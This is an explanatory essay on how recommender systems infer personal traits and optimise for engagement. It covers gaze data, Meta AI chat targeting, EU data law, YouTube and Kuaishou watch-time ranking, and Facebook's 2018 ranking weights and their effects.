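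The biggest change is that these profiles are now easier to build. Six human judges reviewing 100 of the sessions did no better than the best models on most traits, and the automated method was 223 times cheaper. A browser extension such as an ad blocker can already read the advertisements on a page, so its maker could build the profiles without access to Facebook's own data.

Browsing records can also reveal traits, but much of the newest evidence comes from invented users. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) reports scores of 0.98 for inferring health insurance and 0.90 for inferring military veteran status from a week of browsing traces. In *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), language models played 15 personas on real websites, and a classifier could partly distinguish the personas by the size and timing of their encrypted traffic. In both studies, researchers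 assigned the traits and told software to act on them. Real people are less consistent, so scores for them would probably be lower.

### Accurate for a group, wrong about a person

An AUC of 0.88 does not mean that a model is right about 88 per cent of people, and the difference matters most for rare traits. In the Facebook study, 4.3 per cent of the men were labelled gay, which is 43 in every 1,000. Suppose a company sets a cut-off that identifies 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others, which is about what an AUC of 0.88 allows. It would flag 34 gay men and 191 straight men, so only 15 per cent of the men on its list would be gay.

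A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer straight men but misses more gay men. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 1 per cent of straight men finds about a quarter of the gay men. The list then contains 11 gay men and 10 straight men, and misses the other 32 gay men.

Even the 15 per cent list is useful to an advertiser, because gay men are three and a half times as common on it as in the sample. It is very poor evidence for deciding how to treat one man, but it can still hurt him. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even a wrong prediction could threaten a person's freedom or life.

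Published accuracy figures are also weak evidence of what platforms do. Researchers test volunteers whose answers they already have, while platforms have far more data and do not normally publish how well they predict private traits. Some platforms do disclose inferences about their users. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), a study of the data people can request under EU law, found lists of inferred interests in the files from TikTok and Instagram but not in YouTube's. However, an interest in running shoes is much less sensitive than a medical diagnosis, and these lists do not show that the companies store sensitive traits.

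A recommender may not need to store traits such as age or religion, because some combination of the unlabelled numbers that represent a user may closely track them, even if nobody intended it. Chen and colleagues found that gambling advertisements reached economically vulnerable people more often. Advertisers may have targeted these people, or the delivery system may have learned who responds, and researchers cannot tell which from the advertisements alone.

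### What eyes can indicate

Gaze data adds information that people cannot easily control. *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* (Kröger, Lutz and Müller, 2020) reviews research from many fields and concludes that eye-tracking data can contain information about a person's interests, fears and sexual preferences, and can help diagnose some physical and mental health conditions.

The signals behind these claims differ in quality. Where people look, and for how long, indicates interest, although a long look can also mean confusion. Pupils widen with excitement and mental effort, but they also react strongly to light, so a bright scene can hide the effect. Tired people tend to close their eyelids for longer and move their eyes more slowly. Some illnesses also affect eye movement. People with schizophrenia, for example, are on average worse at following a smoothly moving target.

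An average difference of this kind is far from enough to diagnose a person. Clinical studies often compare similar numbers of patients and healthy people under controlled conditions. Among headset users in general, any one illness is rare, so most people flagged by a moderately accurate test would be healthy. Even interest, which a recommender would use most directly, is hard to infer. Adding gaze data to clicks barely improved predictions in the film-choice experiment.

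### Recognising someone by their gaze

The evidence that gaze can identify people is stronger. *Through the looking glass* (Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis, 2026) used a public dataset of 407 college-aged people wearing a virtual-reality headset. A small neural network given about 38 seconds of eye movements identified the correct person 96.61 per cent of the time when everyone watched the same video, and 57.37 per cent of the time when they read text. The headset took 250 readings a second, whereas many consumer models take 60 to 90.

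The 96.61 per cent figure needs some caution. The paper describes training on two sessions from each of the 407 people and testing on a third, which would require 1,221 sessions. But the dataset's 5,020 recordings, at five tasks per session, amount to only about 1,004 sessions. The test must have covered fewer people or divided the data differently.

*Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024) is a much larger study, using recordings from 9,202 people at 72 readings a second on hardware equivalent to Meta's Quest Pro headset. All three researchers had Meta affiliations and used the company's data. The study distinguishes verification, which checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when unlocking a device, from identification, which picks one person out of a pool.

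When verifying identity from 20 seconds of gaze data, recorded as people followed a jumping dot, the best system wrongly rejected 2.4 per cent of genuine users at a setting that lets in one impostor in 50,000. Consumer hardware can therefore record what is distinctive about someone's eyes, at least over the short interval between recordings in this study. The result depended heavily on calibration data, which captures the angle between where an eye appears to point and where it actually looks.

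Identification became less accurate as the pool grew. Even if a check wrongly accepted only one impostor in 50,000, about 20 strangers in a pool of a million would pass as the person sought. Lohr and colleagues estimated that accuracy would drop below chance at around 148,000 people and concluded that gaze alone cannot identify someone in a large enough pool.

The general trend is convincing, but the figure of 148,000 is not, because it comes from extrapolating a curve fitted to a few thousand people. A curve of that shape must eventually reach zero, whatever the data look like. The pool of people to tell apart may also be small in practice, such as when someone already knows a user's city or has a list of 200 employees.

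### Who receives headset gaze data

Headsets need to track the eyes for ordinary reasons, such as letting people select a button by looking at it. Privacy depends on who receives the data. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 papers on headset motion data, distinguishes between the device maker, which controls the sensors; apps and other users who see movement live; and people who obtain recordings later. Only the device maker gets the data before any software protection applies.

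Headset makers differ mainly in what gaze data they pass on to apps. When Apple launched the Vision Pro in 2024, it said that apps and websites would not receive data on where people look, only on what they select with a tap of the fingers. On the 2022 Quest Pro, Meta left eye tracking off by default and said the headset deleted images of the eyes after processing them. Apps could receive the calculated gaze direction if the user agreed, and the app developer's privacy terms then applied. Google's Android XR, the system on Samsung's 2025 headset, also lets apps request gaze data, with separate permissions for coarse and precise tracking.

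Apple's approach gives apps the least gaze data, but withholding the data may not fully protect it. Headsets can save computing power by drawing in full detail only the part of the scene the wearer is looking at, a technique called foveated rendering. *EyeSpy* (2026) describes attacks that infer gaze from the side effects of this technique.

No large platform is publicly known to use gaze to rank its feed, though platforms do not disclose every input. Meta describes predicting actions on Instagram, such as saving a post or finishing a video, which a phone can record without an eye tracker. Most people scroll on phones, so a ranking model would have gaze data for very few users. Meta's published gaze research with Lohr and colleagues is about logging in, and *Gaze Authentication* (Lohr, Proulx and colleagues, 2025) continued that work with 8,849 people.

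### AI chats as personalisation data

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who discusses hiking may see more hiking groups and advertisements for boots. The change covers voice as well as text, and Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that it includes conversations through Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses. When Meta announced the change, it said more than a billion people used the assistant every month.

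*Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025) reports that users cannot opt out, though they can adjust their advertising preferences. Meta did not initially apply the change in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Instagram's revised policy also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user. The American privacy group EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission to suspend the practice, objecting that Meta had launched its AI features in September 2023 and disclosed this use of them only two years later.

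According to The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*, Meta says it excludes sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views. This filter should stop the most direct uses, such as showing someone a drug advertisement after they ask about a symptom, but it is much less clear that it can prevent indirect ones. The Facebook likes study predicted sexual orientation mostly from pages with no obvious connection to it, and chats are usually more detailed than likes. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research showing that language models can infer sensitive traits from what people write, and that this leakage can build up over repeated conversations.

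### Sensitive inferences in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, or that concerns health, sex life or sexual orientation. A company may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that this protection also covers data that reveals such facts indirectly.

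In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner counted as processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court applied the rule to records of visits to websites and apps that reveal such facts. The rule applied whether or not the information was correct and whether or not Meta wanted to learn it. In 2024 the court treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though a customer may be buying for someone else.

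A company therefore cannot escape the rule by showing that its inferences are often wrong. The court has not settled how strong the link between a record and a trait must be. If a weak statistical link were enough, almost any long click log would qualify, since even a taste for curly fries or Britney Spears gives some information about a person's traits. If the link must be obvious, much of what Kosinski and colleagues demonstrated would fall outside the extra protection, though the GDPR's ordinary rules would still apply.

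The GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive when a company processes it to identify someone, which would cover logging in by eye movement. Gaze data used only to estimate interest in a product counts as sensitive only if it also reveals something like a health condition. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data. That ban does not cover the ranking of ordinary posts, so a feed that adapts to someone's inferred health or religion falls mainly under the GDPR.

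## Watch time as the target at YouTube and on short-video apps

Video services rely more heavily on watch time than on any other signal in a click log. YouTube made it the main target of its recommendations in 2012, because a click shows that a title and thumbnail persuaded someone to start a video, but not that the person liked it. In a blog post that August, YouTube explained that its search results and suggestions had favoured videos that attracted clicks, some of them with "cleavage thumbnails", over videos that people went on to watch. The new system favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on later videos as well as the next one.

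Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* dates YouTube's switch to watch time to 15 March 2012. Views fell sharply. Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the system, alternated between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising.

YouTube argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, an argument that relies on revealed preferences. The company also had other reasons to favour watch time. In the same post, it observed that households watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube "a lot of growing to do", and that longer viewing would bring in more revenue for its partners.

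### Expected watch time as odds

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how YouTube used a neural network to rank candidate videos by expected watch time. This is the average time people spend on a video each time YouTube shows it to them, counting zero when they don't click.

The method adapts logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case a click. Normally every showing counts equally in training. YouTube instead weights each click by the time watched and gives each showing without a click a weight of one. If the unit is minutes, a five-minute view counts as five clicks. The model then learns the odds, which are the weighted clicks divided by the showings without a click. For N showings, k clicks and a total of T minutes watched,

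odds = T / (N − k)

true average = T / N

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 100 people watch it for five minutes each. The total watch time is 500 minutes and 900 showings led to no viewing, so the odds are 500/900, or 0.56. This is close to the true average of 0.50 minutes per showing. The odds are always too high by a factor of 1 / (1 − P), where P is the click rate, so the error at this click rate of 10 per cent is 11 per cent.

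The approximation works for YouTube because people click on only a small share of the videos they are offered. At high click rates it can put videos in the wrong order. If 400 of 1,000 people watch a second video for 1.2 minutes each, its true average is 0.48 minutes, slightly below the first video's. Its odds are 480/600, or 0.80, so it would rank well above the first.

### Several targets at once

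A system that ranks only by watch time ignores what people like, share or dismiss. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) described a later Google design that predicts several outcomes for each video. *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) sorts these outcomes into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals.

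The predictions share a set of small networks called experts, and each prediction has its own gate, which determines how much it draws on each expert. Predictions of clicks and likes can therefore use common patterns without one distorting the other. The system then combines the predictions into a weighted ranking score. To reduce position bias, a separate small network learns during training how much a video's place on the screen adds to its clicks, and the system leaves that effect out when it ranks videos for viewers.

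Likes and dismissals are still measures of behaviour, so YouTube also asks people what they thought of a video. Arab News reported that the company had begun using a large, ongoing survey to predict which videos people would rate among the best they had watched recently. The survey asks people to rate videos from one to five stars, and YouTube uses the answers to estimate "valued watchtime", its term for the time people spend on videos they consider worthwhile.

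YouTube now says its recommendations aim to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Its signals include dislikes, "not interested" selections and survey answers, which YouTube describes as a way to understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". Todd Beaupré of YouTube, quoted by Search Engine Journal, said the company was trying to learn how viewers feel as well as what they do.

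Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, doubts that the change is substantial and cites the 2019 paper as evidence that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. The paper confirms that clicks and viewing time were among the targets. But Google did not publish the weights given to each target, so outsiders cannot tell how often a video with a good predicted survey score ranks above one that would keep people watching longer.

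### Duration bias

Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute adds 60 seconds to its watch time, while someone who enjoys a 20-second clip to the end adds only 20. Long videos therefore tend to collect more watch time, and a system trained on watch time may recommend them to people who would have preferred something shorter, a problem called duration bias. Ranking by the percentage watched favours short videos instead, because it is much easier to watch half of a 20-second clip than half of a long video.

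YouTube told creators in 2012 that making videos longer would not necessarily earn them more watch time, since it is harder to hold viewers' attention through a long video. However, in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) found that watch time rose with video length in more than 20 billion records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Over 11 months, the app also showed more and more long videos, which produced more data about them for training its recommender.

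Zhan and colleagues distinguish two effects of video length. People usually spend more time on the longer of two videos that interest them equally, and a forecast of watch time should include this effect. But length also affects which videos the app shows and how much each one counts in training, which can hide what people are interested in. The researchers' correction is meant to keep the first effect and remove the second.

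The method sorts videos into groups of similar length and replaces each watch time with its rank within the group. Suppose nine seconds is longer than 80 per cent of views in a group of very short clips, while 40 seconds is longer than half of the views in a group of three-minute videos. The model is trained to predict 0.8 and 0.5 instead of 9 and 40. To rank new videos, it predicts a value between 0 and 1 for each and converts this back into seconds using the watch times recorded for its group.

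Converting back to seconds restores much of longer videos' advantage. In this example, the short clip scores nine seconds and the three-minute video scores 40, so the longer video still ranks higher, even though the viewer is likely to find the clip more appealing for its length. The correction improves forecasts of watch time, but an app that ranks by those forecasts will still favour long videos.

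In a test on logged views from Kuaishou, the usual approach of predicting seconds directly put 68.4 per cent of video pairs in the right order. The new method scored 71.5 per cent with videos split by length into 20 groups and 70.8 per cent with all videos in one group, so most of the improvement came from predicting ranks rather than from grouping. Grouping did more to reduce the size of the errors, which fell by about a quarter.

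Zhan and colleagues had to adapt YouTube's method to include it in the comparison, because Kuaishou, like TikTok, plays each video automatically in full screen, so there are no unclicked videos to learn from. They treated the longest 40 per cent of views as clicks. This version ordered videos slightly better than direct prediction, but its average error was more than twice as large. With so many views counted as clicks, the odds are no longer close to the true average watch time.

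Kuaishou then tried the new method for 24 hours on 5 per cent of its users, more than 15 million people. Watch time was 0.746 per cent higher than with direct prediction, compared with a typical improvement at the company of about 0.1 per cent. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. Kuaishou adopted the method. A one-day test is too short to show whether people were happier with what they watched or kept coming back.

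Later researchers found other gaps in the method. According to *Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (2023), it gives a single estimate without indicating how uncertain that estimate is. According to *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025), it does not model viewing as a sequence, although people decide repeatedly whether to keep watching.

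### Systems that generate the feed

In 2025, Kuaishou began replacing the usual series of retrieval and ranking models with one large model. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each video has a short code, and similar videos have similar codes. The model takes the codes of videos the user has watched and generates codes for the next ones piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. It generates a whole list at a time, so it can account for how the videos go together.

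A model trained only to continue past viewing would mostly imitate what people watched when an older system chose their videos. Kuaishou therefore also uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. OneRec generates several possible lists for a user, and a second model, the reward model, estimates how the user would respond to each. These estimates are needed because the user sees only one list. Training then makes OneRec more likely to generate lists like the high-scoring ones.

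Deng and colleagues reported a 1.6 per cent rise in watch time on Kuaishou's main feed. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) breaks down the gains from a later version of OneRec by comparing the older system with OneRec alone, and with OneRec when the reward model also chooses among its suggestions before the user sees them. Kuaishou Lite is a second version of the Kuaishou app.

| App and system | Time in the app | Watch time |
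|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, OneRec alone | +0.01% | +0.07% |
| Kuaishou, with reward-model selection | +0.54% | +1.98% |
| Kuaishou Lite, OneRec alone | +0.06% | +0.05% |
| Kuaishou Lite, with reward-model selection | +1.24% | +3.28% |

Kuaishou regards a change of 0.1 per cent in app time as statistically significant, so OneRec alone only matched the old system. Almost all the gain came from the extra selection step. Watch time also rose much more than time in the app, which suggests that some of the additional viewing replaced other activity in the app. Matching the old system was still valuable to Kuaishou, because one model is simpler to run than many. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts OneRec's running costs at only 10.6 per cent of the old system's.

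Relying on a reward model risks reward hacking, in which the recommender finds outputs that the reward model scores highly but users do not like. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) names this as a weakness of the first version. The second version also learns from users' real responses, using a reward adjusted for video length, and raised time in the app by 0.467 per cent on Kuaishou and 0.741 per cent on Kuaishou Lite. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) cites OneMall, a related family of models that Kuaishou built for its shopping service.

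Learning from real responses makes the reward model's mistakes matter less, but it cannot fix a badly chosen reward. If the reward is mainly watch time, a better learner will find more ways to increase it, including for people who wish they watched less.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

Recommenders keep learning while companies test changes to them, which can have unintended effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to reduce late-night use of one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours in the app.

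Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under 30 seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10 per cent of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost made a clip more likely to appear, but not certain, and stopped for each user once one had appeared. The campaign therefore altered at most one of about 400 videos per user on a single day, or 0.25 per cent. Over all eight days, the share was closer to 0.03 per cent.

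Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest, all of whom had used the app on the first day. Only 18.5 per cent of the boosted group received a clip, compared with 2.3 per cent of the others. Even so, average use in the whole boosted group went up.

| During the campaign | Whole boosted group | People who received a clip because of the boost (estimate) |
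|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time in the app, 1 to 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Time on live streams | No significant change | No significant change |

For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day in the app, 2.18 per cent is a little over two minutes. The last column shows the increase if all of it came from the 16.2 per cent of the group who received a clip only because of the boost. Its percentages are relative to the average for all users, and about a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week. People who were awake to receive a clip probably used the app more at night to begin with, so their own late-night use rose by less than the near doubling in that column.

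The effect on late-night use was 6.9 per cent in the week after the campaign and still 3.6 per cent in the eighth week. Total use stayed roughly 0.8 to 1 per cent higher for six weeks, but the increase was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only in the third, fourth and fifth weeks.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to forced exploration. Because of exposure bias, a recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities collects little data that would correct the estimate. The boost put a celebrity video into the feed, people responded to it, and the system adjusted what it showed them afterwards.

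They set this out in a simple mathematical model. Let θ be the share of the feed that a user would ideally give to one kind of video, and let m be the platform's estimate of θ, which is also the share it shows. Viewing increases with the quality of the match, 1 − (θ − m)². New evidence would move the estimate a fraction ω of the way towards θ, but the platform changes the feed only if the move, ω × |θ − m|, is larger than a threshold.

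If θ is 0.9 and the share m is 0.5, the match quality is 0.84. Evidence with an ω of 0.25 would move the estimate by 0.1. If the threshold is 0.05, that move is large enough to raise the share to 0.6 and the match quality to 0.91, so the user watches more. If the threshold is 0.15, the move is too small to change anything. Ordinary use may never produce enough evidence to cross the threshold, but a campaign might.

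In the boosted group, the share of gaming videos in the feed rose by 3.9 per cent during the campaign, anime by 2.2 per cent and celebrity entertainment by 1.5 per cent, while videos about books fell by 2.4 per cent. The categories that gained tended to be common in the feeds of celebrity fans, and most of the changes continued over the next eight weeks. People also watched a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category. Live-stream viewing, which the boost did not apply to, did not change, so it is less likely that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the platform.

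Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign increased late-night use. The evidence for forced exploration is weaker, because the researchers could not observe the recommender's estimates of each user's interests. Celebrity videos, the category the system had supposedly underestimated, rose only from 2.03 to about 2.06 per cent of the feed. If the theory is right, the changes should also be largest for people who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

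Alternatively, the clips may have led people to stay up later for some other reason, and the later hours may have changed the mix of videos. The platform uses the time of day when ranking, so someone who watches more at 2 a.m. may get more gaming videos for that reason alone. Staying up can also become a habit, which would explain why the effect on late-night use faded gradually. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would not produce such a systematic change across categories, but they used daily totals, so they cannot separate a change in taste from a change in viewing hours.

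The comparison may also understate the effect, because both groups used the same recommender and the unboosted group could have received some of the changes. The researchers studied one campaign on one platform and did not measure sleep or well-being. The reminder may have worked for a few people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, the boosted group used it slightly less at night than the unboosted group, but the evidence for this is weak.

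The campaign would have looked like a success to a platform that measured only whether people saw the clips. Luo and colleagues recommend longer tests that also track what the recommender learns. They acknowledge that a company could use the same technique deliberately, promoting unfamiliar videos to find out what keeps people watching.

### Audits of YouTube and extreme content

Critics of YouTube have worried that its recommendations could move viewers step by step from ordinary politics to extremism. If extreme videos hold attention, a system built to increase watch time should recommend more of them. Mozilla lists this rabbit-hole theory among the best-known complaints about the site.

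In 2019 YouTube changed its system to recommend less "borderline" content, videos that come close to breaking its rules. YouTube says that watch time on these videos in the United States fell by 70 per cent that year, counting only views that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. The company chose both the definition and the measure, so the figure is not an independent audit.

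Viewing records alone cannot separate the effect of recommendations from people's own tastes. To separate them, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Several accounts first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then continued with the videos the person had chosen, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always picking a recommended video. The difference between that account and the others shows what the person's own choices added.

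On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people did. The gap was widest for people who watched a lot of highly partisan material. In a second test, accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage changed more slowly.

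Annie Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence among real viewers in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, which tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group accounted for most viewing of extremist channels. These people tended to have scored high on racial and gender resentment in earlier surveys, and they usually reached the videos through subscriptions or links from other sites.

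*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people that tested whether recommendations change opinions. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and randomly varied whether the recommendations were politically balanced or slanted. Slanted recommendations somewhat influenced what people chose to watch but had little detectable effect on their views about policies such as gun control and the minimum wage.

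Early critics may have expected a larger effect from recommendations partly because much of their evidence could not separate their influence from what viewers already wanted to watch. YouTube had also changed its system before these studies began, so the critics could still have been right about earlier years. Optimising for watch time does not automatically favour extreme material, because most people do not want to watch it and a system that predicts their behaviour accurately is unlikely to recommend it to them.

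The later studies do not rule out some harm. An average across many accounts can miss a few people whom recommendations affect strongly, and findings about partisan videos may not apply to extremist ones. The opinion experiments exposed people to slanted recommendations only briefly, whereas viewers may use the site for years. Liu and colleagues also note that experiments of a size academics can afford cannot detect very small effects, which could still matter on a site with billions of viewers.

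## Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking weights

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, Facebook's main feed, would favour posts from friends and family over posts from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Axios reported that the company would also stop measuring success by time spent, the kind of target YouTube had adopted six years earlier, and look at engagement such as comments instead. Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

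Zuckerberg said the change was meant to improve users' well-being. He said research showed that passively watching videos and reading news was not as good for people as interacting with each other. He presented the change as a sacrifice, telling users he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

Facebook also had a commercial reason, according to internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on the documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, that people were writing fewer posts of their own, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, because people "will probably leave the app if it's bad for them", as one employee said in a training video.

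### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook measured its progress with a points system.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

The feed used a weighted sum of predictions to favour the posts expected to produce the most interaction. Four significant comments were worth 120 points, more than 100 likes were worth, and the table did not distinguish congratulations from quarrels. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

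In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the change. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos and articles about animals did much worse. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and cited it in a memo.

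### What Facebook measured and what its staff feared

Tests in August 2018 found that people were spending less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments had slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. One memo reported that users considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. The surveys alone do not show that the new weights caused this.

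The evidence on outrage is correlational. Researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent among reshares". This is a good reason not to reward reshares heavily, but it does not show how much more of this material people saw because of the 2018 change.

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers described what political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

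The 80 per cent figure is the party's own estimate, and politicians may like to blame Facebook for their own conduct. But the admission is embarrassing, and parties in several countries gave much the same account. This is fairly strong evidence that campaigners believed the weights rewarded attacks and acted on that belief.

It is much weaker evidence that political debate as a whole became nastier. The security firm Constella Intelligence found a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics, but the 15 months it studied began after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could have raised tempers regardless of what Facebook did. An internal report recorded the parties' worries about long-term effects on democracy, but those worries don't show that the effects occurred.

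### The weight of the angry reaction

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016, including "love", "sad" and "angry". In 2017 it told the news site Mashable that they counted "a little more than likes". Merrill and Oremus (2021) report that, according to the documents, a reaction counted five times as much as a like. Their Washington Post article, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traces how the weights changed.

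| From | "Angry", in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, low-quality news and posts against vaccines. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "angry" was the least used reaction and that "love" had far more influence on the feed. Facebook's figures support this. In a typical week, users clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, the "angry" clicks were worth about 2 billion points and the "love" clicks 55 billion.

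The weight therefore cannot have made much difference to most posts. But angry reactions were concentrated on certain posts, and a weight of five could have raised their ranking considerably.

After Facebook cut the weight to zero in September 2020, data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", while their level of activity stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus do not give the size of these effects. Facebook also changed other weights in the same period. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes.

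### Fixes adopted and refused

Staff had proposed cutting the angry reaction's weight more than a year earlier, in July 2019. At the last minute, the company dropped a plan to do so worldwide because it preferred not to distinguish between emotions. Some employees also had doubts about reducing the weight. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Facebook also rejected a proposal to remove the angry reaction button.

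In April 2019 the company introduced a way to demote posts that drew an unusually large share of angry reactions, although the documents don't make clear where it applied this or whether it helped. Demotion also had little effect on posts with extremely high ranking scores. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. A typical post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion, so a post could have its score halved and still stay at the top of the feed.

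Another proposal was to reduce "downstream MSI", a boost for posts likely to draw comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

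The clearest evidence in the documents about the company's priorities is only one employee's summary of a meeting. Facebook was willing to reduce the spread of harmful posts when doing so reduced engagement only slightly. In August 2021 it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Facebook's staff had made a narrower claim, that the weights rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, accepted that people find ways to exploit any optimisation and said a team worked on limiting this. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper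 of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders and employees.

### Two experiments during the 2020 election

Academics working with Meta ran two experiments to test how changes to people's feeds affected them. Both ran from late September to late December 2020, around the US presidential election, with adults who had agreed to take part.

In the first experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chronological feed and left the others with the normal one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The sample was 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). In the second, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook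 users, again from a sample of 23,000 (*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, 2023).

The table shows the effects on Facebook, compared with the normal feed. The figures come from the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* and Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

| | Chronological feed | No reshares |
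|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | About a fifth less | About 5% less |
| Political content | +15.2% | Nearly −20% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | −30.6% |
| Uncivil content | −43% | Not given |
| Share from politically like-minded sources (normally 53.7%) | 48.1% | 51.1% |
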